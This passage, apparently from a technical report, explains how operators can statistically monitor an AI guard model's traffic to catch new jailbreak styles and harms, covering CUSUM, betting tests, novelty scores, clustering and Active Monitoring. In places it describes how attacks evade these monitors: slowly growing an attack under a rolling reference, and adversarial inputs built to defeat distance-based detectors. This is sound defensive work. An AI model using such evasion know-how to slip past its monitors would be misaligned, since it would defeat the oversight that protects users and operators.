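Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. After a shift of 1.5, the sum climbs by an average of $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ an hour, so the higher threshold adds only one hour of delay. A shift of 0.5 cancels the allowance, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations, and the delay is much longer.

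The guard in the example service normally gives uncertain results for 2% of requests, or 833 an hour. If the variation is purely random, the standard deviation is 29. The new jailbreak style could add 42 uncertain results an hour, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

To get one false alarm a quarter across twenty streams, each stream needs an ARL of 43,680 hours, or five years. That is beyond SAS's table, but *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund:

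$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the shift minus $k$. With no shift, $\Delta = -0.5$, and an ARL of 43,680 requires $h \approx 8.8$. With a shift of 1.5, $\Delta = 1$, and the same formula gives a delay of about 9.5 hours. Separate hourly tests with the same false alarm rate would take more than eight days on average, because each one ignores the evidence from earlier hours. They do better on sudden jumps. For a shift of 5, they would take little more than an hour and the CUSUM about two.

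The ARL is only an average, so false alarms can still come early. A monitor with independent tests and an ARL of one quarter has a 63% chance of a false alarm within the first quarter. A badly designed monitor with about the same ARL could go off on its first day half the time and otherwise stay silent for six months. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) showed that a class of monitors called e-detectors cannot behave this way. With a threshold of $b$, an e-detector's chance of a false alarm by time $t$ is at most $t/b$. If $b$ is 13 weeks, the chance in the first week is at most 7.7%.

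### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate is easier to judge next to the number of real threats. Sangfor, the security company whose guard model appeared earlier, identified 15 threats that required an update in about two months. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of them, or 12, and raises one alarm for each. At 34 false alarms a week, it also raises 293 false alarms in that time. The share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is

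$$\frac{12}{12 + 293} \approx 4\%.$$

The staff cost depends on how long analysts take to investigate each alarm. The table is based on assumed times of 45 minutes to dismiss a false alarm and four hours to confirm a real one.

| False alarms, all 20 streams | Level per test | False alarms in two months | Precision | Analyst hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 a week | 1% | 293 | 4% | 31 |
| 1 a week | 0.03% | 8.7 | 58% | 6.3 |
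| 1 a quarter | 0.0023% | 0.7 | 95% | 5.6 |

Nearly all the saving comes from reducing 34 false alarms a week to one. Reducing them further, to one a quarter, saves only about six more hours over the two months. The table assumes that every setting catches 12 threats, although a stricter monitor would catch fewer or catch them later. If the strictest setting missed even one more threat than the middle one, most operators would probably regret choosing it. For a service that meets a new threat every four days, one false alarm a week is a more sensible target than one a quarter. A service with one real threat a year would need a stricter setting, because at one false alarm a week fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

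Even 31 hours a week is only about a quarter of the time needed to label 1,000 requests a day. The larger problem is that analysts who dismiss 24 false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* warns that frequent false alarms in disease monitoring can similarly reduce the credibility of a true one. The alarms also come at all hours, so about 26 of the 34 each week would fall outside a 40-hour working week, which matters if each one wakes somebody up.

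### Betting tests and Ville's inequality

Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence sequences, betting tests limit the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and can't borrow. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the bettor should not expect to get rich. *Ville's inequality* makes this precise. If $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ fair bets,

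$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

A *conformal test martingale* applies this idea to a stream of data. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Give each item a number $v$ for how strange it looks. For a guard model, this could be the guard's score.
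2. Compare the new item with $n$ earlier ones. Its conformal p-value is the share of all $n+1$ items that look stranger, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the wealth by $1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$, choosing $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and $1$ before seeing $p$.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches $c$.

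With $\varepsilon = -1$, the bettor gains from strange items. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 125 and set off an alarm if the threshold is $c = 100$.

Dilution affects betting tests too. Suppose a share $e$ of requests have p-values close to zero and the rest are ordinary. With a small bet of size $a = |\varepsilon|$, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about $ae/2 - a^2/24$ per request. The best choice is $a = 6e$, which gives $1.5e^2$, so reaching a wealth of 100 takes about

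$$\frac{\ln 100}{1.5\,e^2} \approx \frac{3.1}{e^2}$$

requests. At a mixing rate of 0.1%, that is 3.1 million, similar to the 3.7 million for a single KS test at the 5% level. This is a good result, since the 1% limit covers the monitor's whole life, but it requires the operator to know the mixing rate in advance. With $\varepsilon = -1$, the wealth would tend to shrink at any mixing rate below about 10%.

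### Adapting to harmless changes

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change in the data, whether or not it hurts the model. WATCH is designed to ignore mild changes in the inputs. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors, which requires labels. When the first detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs. If the model's errors on the new inputs match those on similar old ones, the second martingale stays low and WATCH raises no alarm. If both martingales rise, WATCH attributes the problem to inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting. If only the error martingale rises, WATCH attributes the problem to a change in the correct labels.

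Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data, with a mild change after the 500th of 3,000 test points. The model's prediction intervals remained at least as reliable as intended, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. On harmful changes in three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 labelled points, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. Both had a 1% limit on false alarms over the whole run.

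A guard model would need many more labels than that, because the new jailbreak style affects fewer than one label in a thousand in the audit of passed requests. Reweighting may also fail on embeddings. Leong tried a similar method on four guards. For three of them, the program separated old and new requests perfectly, then gave all the old ones the same minimum weight, so the adjustment did almost nothing. Reducing the embeddings of two of these guards to 32 dimensions fixed most of the problem on a set of real jailbreaks.

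### A limit for life or an average

A limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm suits a monitor that runs once, such as a trial of a new guard. It suits a permanent service less well because the bettor tends to lose money on ordinary traffic. With $\varepsilon = -1$, the bettor's wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per request, so almost nothing would be left if a change arrived after a month.

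As with the running risk, the usual solution is to start a new test at every step. Here, each new test is a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1. The operator adds up the bettors' wealth and raises an alarm when the total reaches $c$. After $t$ steps without drift, the expected total is $t$, and the ARL is at least $c$. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues offer as an alternative to the lifetime limit. It is one of the e-detectors that *E-detectors* (2022) introduced, so Ramdas's limit on early false alarms also applies.

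Restarting can also preserve the lifetime limit if later bettors start with less and less, so that the starting stakes never total more than 1. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, found that for a general class of monitors, this makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. There is also some chance that the monitor never detects the change, which makes the average delay infinite. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) documents software that offers both the standard martingale and a restarting version with a lifetime limit.

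Monitoring many streams with these methods slows detection relatively little. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% across twenty streams, each stream needs a threshold of 2,000 instead of 100. The logarithm of the threshold rises from 4.6 to 7.6, so detection takes about 65% longer.

### When the guarantee fails

Ville's inequality holds whenever the bets are fair. For conformal martingales, the bets are fair if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the same items is equally likely. Real traffic seldom meets this condition exactly, so the bets may not be fair.

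*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a conformal martingale on forecasting errors from five public data streams, including weather and electricity use. At the 5% level, the guarantee would allow about 7 of 135 runs to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable data. The real streams may have changed during the test, so some of the alarms may have been correct, but the full system also raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 real runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. *E-detectors* proves that its methods control the average run length (ARL) without requiring independent data, but the bets must still be fair for the data, and bets that assume exchangeability are not fair when the data aren't exchangeable.

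A follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), isolated one cause. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. In a simulation without drift, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a fixed model. A drift monitor can easily have the same fault. If it computes a statistic every hour over the past 24 hours, consecutive values share 23 hours of traffic. Feeding these values into a betting test as if each came from entirely new traffic would break the test's guarantee.

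Requests from the same conversation also depend on each other. Suppose each session contains $m = 10$ requests and any two scores in the same session have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$. The variance of the average score is then larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 3.7.$$

A test on the average score, set for a 1% false alarm rate, would actually give false alarms about 18% of the time. Taking one request per session reduces the problem, and Leong recommends something similar but notes that it does not make traffic exchangeable. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes another common remedy, which is to model the dependence and monitor the model's prediction errors. These errors are harder to interpret than the original readings.

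Seasonal patterns cause a similar problem. The influenza study simulated CUSUM charts with a target ARL of 400. When the charts treated normal conditions as constant, the actual ARL was between 267 and 296 in two of the three scenarios and above 430 in the other. Charts that adjusted for changing conditions had ARLs between 397 and 402. For a chatbot, the simplest adjustment is to compare each hour with the same hour of the week in the reference window.

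Even without any of these patterns, the operator has to estimate what is normal. Gandy and Kvaløy showed that errors in the estimated mean substantially affect a CUSUM's ARL, even when the mean is estimated from 1,000 past readings. Suppose the operator estimates the mean for the twenty-stream CUSUM from four weeks of hourly readings. About one estimate in six will be too low by at least one standard error, and an error of that size reduces the ARL from 43,680 hours to about 23,700. Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy is to resample the reference data many times to see how far off the mean could be, then raise the threshold until the target ARL holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Here, this raises $h$ from 8.8 to about 9.7 and adds roughly an hour of delay.

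Betting tests have the same weakness if they assume a known mean. Leong simulated one on streams of 500 guard scores with a false-alarm limit of 5%. False alarms occurred in at most 0.8% of streams when the mean was known, and in 1.0–4.5% when the test estimated it from 500 scores. The example service receives 500 requests in 43 seconds, so a test with a slightly wrong mean could reach its lifetime false-alarm limit within minutes.

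### Calibrating on quiet traffic

Because the assumptions often fail, an operator should set the threshold by running the monitor on real traffic from a period when the guard worked well:

1. Choose a period when audits found a normal miss rate. Keep its weekends and busy days, because the monitor will have to cope with them too.
2. Set aside the latest part of the period for checking.
3. Divide the rest into replays, such as one week each, and run the complete monitor on every replay with all its streams. Put the streams on a common scale first, for example by dividing each by its usual standard deviation.
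4. Record the highest value that any stream reaches in each replay.
5. Set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of these maxima exceed it.
6. Run the monitor on the traffic set aside, and count the alarms.

For example, a year of quiet traffic gives 52 weekly maxima. A threshold just below the fourth highest would have given false alarms in four weeks of that year, or about one a quarter. The method doesn't assume anything about how requests depend on each other within a week, because the replays contain the same dependence. It also accounts for repeated and parallel tests, since each maximum is taken over every hour and every stream.

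The threshold is still uncertain because it depends on a handful of extreme weeks. With 52 independent weeks, the true rate could plausibly be from about one to seven false alarms a year. Leong used 50 short replays for each of four guards and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima. This should have given false alarms in about 3% of streams, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Those rates were not a fully independent check, because one calibration stream contained the same 500 prompts as every test stream.

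An operator without a year of data can build artificial weeks by sampling past days. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) set CUSUM thresholds by resampling quiet data, and with suitable settings its method came very close to a target ARL of 200 on normally distributed readings. For a guard model, the operator should sample whole days and match the day of the week. Shuffling individual requests would break up sessions and remove daily cycles, so the artificial weeks would vary less than real ones and the threshold would be too low.

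The final check also needs a lot of data. Leong's betting test gave no false alarms in 40 quiet streams, but the upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate was 8.8%. An operator who expects one false alarm a quarter learns little from seeing none or two in a quarter. Four or more would be strong evidence that the threshold is too low, since a correctly set threshold would produce that many in only about 2% of quarters.

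The replayed traffic has to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. Leong's KS monitor raised over five times as many false alarms on a mixture of harmless prompts as on the more uniform prompts used to calibrate it. If the quiet period includes an unnoticed attack, the maxima rise and the monitor becomes less sensitive to similar attacks later.

### Launches, holidays and slow attacks

Replaying traffic from the calibration period cannot show how the monitor will respond to events that period did not contain. Four product launches and six public holidays a year could cause ten false alarms, more than twice the allowance of one a quarter. Operators know most of these dates in advance, but switching off the monitor for a few days around them is risky because a new product can attract new attacks.

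For a launch, the operator can do better by putting the new product's traffic in its own stream. The old streams then keep their references and thresholds, and auditors can label extra requests from the new stream until it has a reference. For a holiday, the operator can use the same holiday last year as the reference, or leave the monitor on and treat simultaneous alarms from many streams as a single incident. Some requests still need labels in both cases, because an attack could begin on the same day.

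Ordinary traffic eventually moves so far from a fixed reference that the monitor may stay in alarm permanently. Leong suggests a rolling reference, but like KSWIN's moving window, a rolling reference can hide a slow attack. Suppose a new jailbreak style grows steadily from nothing to 2% of a stream over 100 days. A fixed reference from before the attack would eventually differ from current traffic by 2 percentage points, while a reference that is always seven days old would never differ by more than 0.14 points. The number of requests needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the rolling monitor would need about 200 times as many. An attacker who knew about the rolling reference could also deliberately increase an attack slowly.

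Han and colleagues observed a similar effect in forecasting. A model that kept learning adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. A frozen copy's errors stayed high, so a monitor could still have detected the change later.

An operator can use a rolling reference for hourly alarms about sudden changes and a fixed reference for a comparison perhaps once a month, with a person reading examples of the kinds of request that have become more common. The fixed reference will eventually need replacing, and the safest time is after an audit large enough to show that the guard's miss rate on recent traffic is still acceptable. Without that audit, the new reference could already contain the attack.

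## Finding a new attack style while it is still rare

A new jailbreak style that accounts for 10 or 100 of a service's million daily requests barely changes the totals. The dilution formula implies that a KS test on all traffic would need windows of about a year to detect 100 such requests a day. A monitor can do much better if it examines requests one at a time, sets aside those that look unfamiliar, and checks whether they resemble each other.

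Researchers who study data streams used this approach long before guard models existed. Sethi and Kantardzic described OLINDDA, a 2007 algorithm that queues unfamiliar items and periodically clusters them. It merges each cluster with a similar known one or records it as new. They warned that such methods fail when the change does not form a cluster of its own. Guard models also face much rarer groups than researchers usually test. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) describes a new class that makes up 5% of the data as an extreme case. In the example service, a style with 100 requests a day makes up 0.01% of traffic.

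### Distance from the known classes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guard model that also measures how unfamiliar each request is. The guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. For each request $x$, the detector averages the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to get a list of numbers $f(x)$. It then computes the *Mahalanobis distance* to the average $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data:

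$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)}, \qquad c \in \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, alone and together, so the distance measures deviations relative to that variation. For example, suppose a request differs from the safe average by 1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.5 on an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. The deviations are 0.5 and 5 standard deviations, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.0$, almost all of it from the second feature. The detector flags a request if the smaller of its two class distances exceeds a cut-off, such as the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

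The team tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten techniques that included ciphers, translation and invented personas, and on 954 ordinary prompts. At the 99th percentile, the detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 96.1%, the highest of the four detection methods compared.

These rates imply that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although a 99th-percentile cut-off should flag about 1% of familiar text. More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so these 33 mistakes hardly affected the score. In the example service, where the new style makes up 1,000 of a million daily requests, the same rates would produce about 36,000 flags a day, with fewer than 3% on requests in the new style.

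The test may also have been easier than live traffic. Yang and colleagues limited the guard's training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, to match the typical length of queries to a toll-road company's assistant. Many jailbreak templates are far longer, so the detector could have recognised some by length or format alone. On a general chatbot, a pasted contract might look as unfamiliar to the detector as a jailbreak. Yang and colleagues also used 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as training examples of unfamiliar text, which trained the detector to separate jailbreaks from plain questions.

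### Distance from the nearest training texts

Sangfor's production system measures novelty differently. Ming and colleagues convert each request into an embedding $\phi(x)$ with BGE-M3, a general-purpose embedding model, and find the ten most similar texts in the guard's training data. The novelty score is the average distance to them:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_{10}(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr).$$

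Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less similar texts. A request with an average similarity of 0.6 to its ten nearest neighbours has a novelty score of 0.4.

The process from score to decision has four steps:

1. Score every training text against the rest of the training data, and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of those scores.
2. Keep each live request that scores above the cut-off.
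3. Group the kept requests into clusters.
4. When a cluster reaches 30 members, send it to the security staff, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

After each retraining, the system recalculates the cut-off with the new examples included, so a category the guard has learned no longer looks new.

Nearest neighbours have an advantage over class averages when the training data cover many topics. A request can lie close to the average of all safe texts without resembling any of them. Mahalanobis distance could then mark the request as familiar even though its ten nearest texts are all far away. The choice of embedding also matters. AdaptiveGuard's features come from a model trained to separate safe from unsafe prompts, and that model may discard differences in topic that a general-purpose embedding keeps.

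### What Sangfor's comparison measured

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard's detector on their six new threats. It flagged nothing in two of the new-content categories, false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. On the other four threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the texts. Their explanation is that the two misinformation categories look like ordinary text, so a detector designed to flag unusual inputs misses them.

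The detector's failure to flag two categories is serious, but the 20–60% range is hard to interpret. The texts were training batches of about 4,000 examples that language models had written for the guard, and about half of each batch was harmless. If the detector flagged 40% of a batch, it could have found 80% of the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones, or 40% of both. The harmless half also can't show how often the detector would wrongly flag ordinary traffic. For the new jailbreak techniques, that half consisted of acceptable requests rewritten in the same strange style, which a novelty detector should flag too.

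Gambling is also new content in ordinary wording, but it was one of the four threats the detector reacted to, so the detector does not miss all new content.

Sangfor sells the competing product, and Ming and colleagues published no comparable figures for their own novelty score. They argued that a new category is far from the training data in meaning even when its wording is ordinary. That is plausible for gambling, but less so for the question about Chongqing's hot pot, which a general-purpose embedding would probably place among other questions about food. Some training texts might be close to it there.

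The company's security staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent research papers and security forums. They don't rely on the score for this because the techniques are too varied for automatic detection to be reliable. The score is used only to find new kinds of harm, and even those are found mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the guard. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many clusters reached the reviewers, how many they rejected, or whether a cluster was the first sign of any of the 15 threats. The method is reasonable in principle, but there is no public evidence of how well it works.

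### Why new wording and new harms need different detectors

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a study of ordinary text classification, helps explain why one detector may miss what another finds. It separates changes in background features, such as style or genre, from changes in the features that determine the label. It compares two signals of unfamiliar text, which are perplexity (how improbable the wording is under a language model) and a classifier's confidence in its answer.

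Perplexity was better than confidence at telling unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, as measured by AUC, in 11 of 12 comparisons where the style or source of the text changed. For example, with a model trained on short movie reviews, its AUC for detecting reviews of local businesses was 0.99, against 0.58 for confidence. But when the new texts belonged to classes missing from the training data, confidence was better in both comparisons, with 0.79 against 0.60 on news topics and 0.89 against 0.75 on encyclopedia entries.

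A classifier's confidence depends on the features it uses to choose a label, so a new style that doesn't change those features won't change the confidence. Perplexity depends on every part of a text, so it is good for detecting a new style, but ordinary variation in wording can hide a new topic.

This suggests using perplexity or embedding distance to find new jailbreak styles. The case for using confidence to find new harms is weaker. It rests on two comparisons in which classifiers chose between four or five topics, so a text on another topic often fitted none of them well. A guard usually chooses between harmful and acceptable, and it may confidently label a plain question about betting as acceptable.

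### How long a cluster of thirty takes

A monitor that waits for 30 similar requests needs $30/(rq)$ days, where $r$ is the number of requests in the new style each day and $q$ is the share flagged for scoring above the novelty cut-off. The table uses the 20% and 60% from Sangfor's test of AdaptiveGuard as plausible values of $q$, and assumes that every flagged request in the style joins the same cluster.

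| Share above the cut-off | Style at 10 a day | Style at 100 a day | Requests sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 days | 7 hours | 30 |
| 60% | 5 days | 12 hours | 50 |
| 20% | 15 days | 36 hours | 150 |

The number of requests sent before the alarm depends only on $q$, so a slow attack takes longer to find but does no more harm before the alarm. If the guard misses 80% of the new style, between 24 and 120 harmful requests get through before the cluster is complete. The random audit described earlier would be far slower. With 1,000 labels a day, it would take about four months on average to find its first example of a style that appears in 10 requests a day.

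Harmless requests can also look unfamiliar, so this method flags some of them too. If live traffic resembled the training data, a 99th-percentile cut-off would flag 1% of it, or 10,000 requests a day in the example service. Reading them all at a minute each would take 167 hours, a day's work for about 21 people. The share flagged in real traffic is likely to be higher, because the cut-off comes from the guard's training data and users ask about many things that those data don't cover. At AdaptiveGuard's rate of 3.5%, 35,000 requests a day would be flagged.

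Clustering can find a rare style much faster than counting flagged requests, because it compares the new requests with each other instead of with the daily total. Suppose 10,000 flagged requests a day is normal and the variation is purely random, so the standard deviation is 100. If a new style added 1,000 a day, the count would make it obvious on the first day. A style that added 100 a day would take about nine days to reach three standard deviations, and one that added 10 a day would take about two and a half years.

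Clustering also reduces how much reviewers have to read. If all 10,000 requests flagged in a day fell into clusters of exactly 30, reviewers would see at most 333 clusters. At five minutes each, that would take 28 hours. The real number should be lower, because many flagged requests will be isolated oddities and many clusters will be larger than 30.

An operator also has to decide how long to keep flagged requests. If the monitor clusters each day's requests separately, a style with 10 requests a day will almost never reach the minimum of 30. If it keeps them for a month, any harmless topic that adds one flagged request a day will also reach 30. Lowering the minimum to 10 would find the style with 10 requests a day in one day when $q$ is 100%, but could triple the number of clusters to review. Sangfor's minimum has another purpose, since its system needs at least 30 examples of a threat to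 generate new training data. An operator who only wants an early warning could choose a smaller minimum.

The table is optimistic for jailbreaks because people use the same jailbreak to ask for many kinds of harmful help, and an embedding that mostly captures topic may group these requests by subject instead of style. If 10 requests a day were spread evenly over ten subjects and the embedding separated them, each cluster would take 30 days to fill even with $q$ at 100%. A new kind of harm is less likely to split this way because its requests share a subject, which may be one reason the method suits Sangfor's new categories better than its new techniques.

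Attackers could also try to avoid detection. In tests on image classifiers, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that attacks designed to account for a Mahalanobis detector reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0% and still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Deciding which clusters to read

Most clusters of unfamiliar requests will be harmless, and some of the harmful ones will be attacks the guard already blocks. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that helps separate these cases. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system groups the summaries by meaning. To study its safety classifiers, Anthropic had another model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

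The ratings and flags mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to possible misses. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Clusters with low ratings but many flags pointed to false positives, including advice on job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

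Reviewers could use the same comparison on novelty clusters, starting with those whose requests a stronger model rates as harmful but the guard mostly passes. Rating ten requests from each of 333 clusters would take 3,330 model calls a day, which would cost little compared with 28 hours of staff time. As in an audit by a stronger model, though, clusters containing a harm that this model misses would go to the bottom of the list.

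Clusters can also reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt structure for explicit role-play, and some of the prompts would have evaded simple text matching. But *Clio* warns that the system is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that its clustering can handle rare topics poorly. Anthropic treats the system's results as leads for people to investigate and takes no automatic action on them. When Anthropic launched a feature that let the model operate a computer, it ran the system only on conversations that used the feature. Running the system only on requests above a novelty cut-off would similarly make a rare attack style a larger part of the sample.

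### Judging a suspected jailbreak by its effect

Another way to recognise a new jailbreak is to test whether it works. Piet and colleagues call their version Active Monitoring. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer many different harmful questions, however the jailbreak is worded. The process has three steps:

1. Check the chatbot's reply with a moderation model, and continue only if the reply is harmful.
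2. Ask a language model to separate the harmful question from the text around it and put a placeholder in its place. GPT-4o-mini did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. Insert ten known harmful questions into the template, one at a time, and send each result to a small chatbot. Count how many different kinds of harm appear in the replies, and call the template a jailbreak if there are at least five.

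Each of the ten questions concerns a different kind of harm because, when a prompt is long or written for a single purpose, the chatbot may ignore the inserted question and answer the original one. All ten replies would then be harmful in the same way, so the count would be one.

On the JailbreaksOverTime data, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply, while wrongly flagging 1% of benign queries. That is worse than the team's weekly retrained detector, but the order reversed on the unfamiliar AutoDAN and GCG attacks:

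| Attack | Prompts that got a harmful reply | Caught by Active Monitoring | Caught by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The last two columns count only the prompts that got a harmful reply. Across all prompts, including failed attempts, Active Monitoring caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG ones. Most of its misses occurred because the second step couldn't separate the attack from the question when part of the text was nonsense. The 2,800 prompts also came from only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG attack texts, each combined with 50 questions, so a few unusual attack texts could have changed the results considerably. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that testing a prompt's effect can reveal attacks that a classifier trained on earlier wording misses.

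Active Monitoring can only find a jailbreak after it has worked, because the first step requires a harmful reply. This is acceptable for a monitor, which is meant to find the requests that the guard let through, but the first people to use a new attack style will already have received harmful replies.

The more important limit is that the method finds new forms of attack, not new kinds of harmful content. A plain question about gambling has no jailbreak around it, so removing the question leaves an almost empty template, and the chatbot should refuse most of the ten test questions placed in it. The method also misses jailbreaks that work for only one harmful request, because the chatbot refuses the test questions there too. It can also miss new content because the moderation model may not recognise the original reply as harmful if the category is outside its policy.

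The number of extra replies needed depends on how often the chatbot gives harmful ones. When Piet and colleagues ran their roughly 19,700 WildChat queries through Mistral, a small chatbot with weak safeguards, the moderation model flagged the replies to about 1,200 of them, or 6%. At that rate, the example service would have to test about 61,000 requests a day, using 610,000 extra replies. A chatbot that refuses more often would need far fewer extra replies.

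If 1% of benign queries were still misclassified as jailbreaks, the service would have about 10,000 wrong flags a day, as many as from the novelty cut-off. Piet and colleagues therefore suggested using the method to flag possible threats for analysts instead of retraining on its results automatically. The second step could shorten the list. It removes the harmful question, so an operator could cluster the remaining templates, and requests in the same style would no longer be split up by subject. At the measured rates, a style with 10 requests a day would produce four to six flagged templates a day and reach 30 templates in five to eight days. Nearly identical templates from unrelated accounts are suspicious well before that, so a minimum of five or ten templates might be enough.

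### Reports from people

People can report a new attack before it appears in the traffic, so its mixing rate doesn't matter. A bounty gives people who know about a working jailbreak a reason to tell the operator. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any harmful request, in its deployed systems. It also aims to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to provide a single channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an earlier bounty on a previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak.

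Customers are better placed to report new kinds of harm because they know which requests are unacceptable in their own business. A bank, for example, has a reason to look for gambling requests that a general guard was never trained to block. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would not uncover these requests, since the guard already allows them without a jailbreak.

A single report can also save an operator from waiting for a cluster to form. The operator can search recent traffic for the reported example's nearest neighbours, including requests that scored below the novelty cut-off. Sangfor's staff need about two hours to confirm a threat and assemble examples of it, whereas a cluster growing by 10 requests a day takes at least three days to reach staff. However, an operator who relies on reports alone will miss attack styles that nobody notices or chooses to report.

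## How drift detectors fare on data that changes or is under attack

Researchers have tested drift detectors for about two decades on data such as electricity prices, insect sensor readings and network traffic. Their results can help an operator decide which methods to trust. But many published scores come from tests on changes that are unusually easy to detect, and under some scoring methods, a detector can raise its score by raising alarms at random.

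### What counts as a correct alarm

To score a detector, researchers need a stream that changes at a known time and a rule for which alarms are correct. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* sets a maximum acceptable delay, $\delta_{\max}$. If an artificial change starts at $d_s$ and ends at $d_e$, an alarm is correct when it comes between $d_s$ and $d_e + \delta_{\max}$, and false otherwise. Precision is again the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of changes that the detector catches. The F1 score combines the two, as it did for guard models.

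Suppose a stream changes suddenly at record 30,000 and the maximum delay is 2,500 records. A detector raises alarms at records 12,000, 31,000 and 40,000. Only the second is correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The delay is 1,000 records, or 40% of the maximum.

Average delay can mislead because it leaves out missed changes, so a detector that catches only the most obvious changes may look fast. Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, proposed other measures, such as the average time between false alarms. An operator can easily convert that time into alarms per week, but it depends on the stream's length, so researchers can't use it to compare results across datasets.

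### Why artificial changes are easier to detect

Researchers seldom know exactly when real data changed, so most comparisons of drift detectors use artificial streams, as *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) explains. The paper also describes two real datasets with known changes. In the first, on electricity prices in New South Wales, three inputs that had been constant started to fluctuate on 2 May, when trading between Australian states began. Almost any monitor of those inputs would detect that change. In the second, on airline flights, the change is the difference between weekdays and weekends, which most operators would want a monitor to ignore.

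Artificial changes can be extreme. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (2024) used five artificial datasets in which the correct labels reverse at three points, so a classifier that was right 90% of the time would then be right 10% of the time. In the example service, by contrast, misses quadruple while overall accuracy falls by only 0.07 percentage points.

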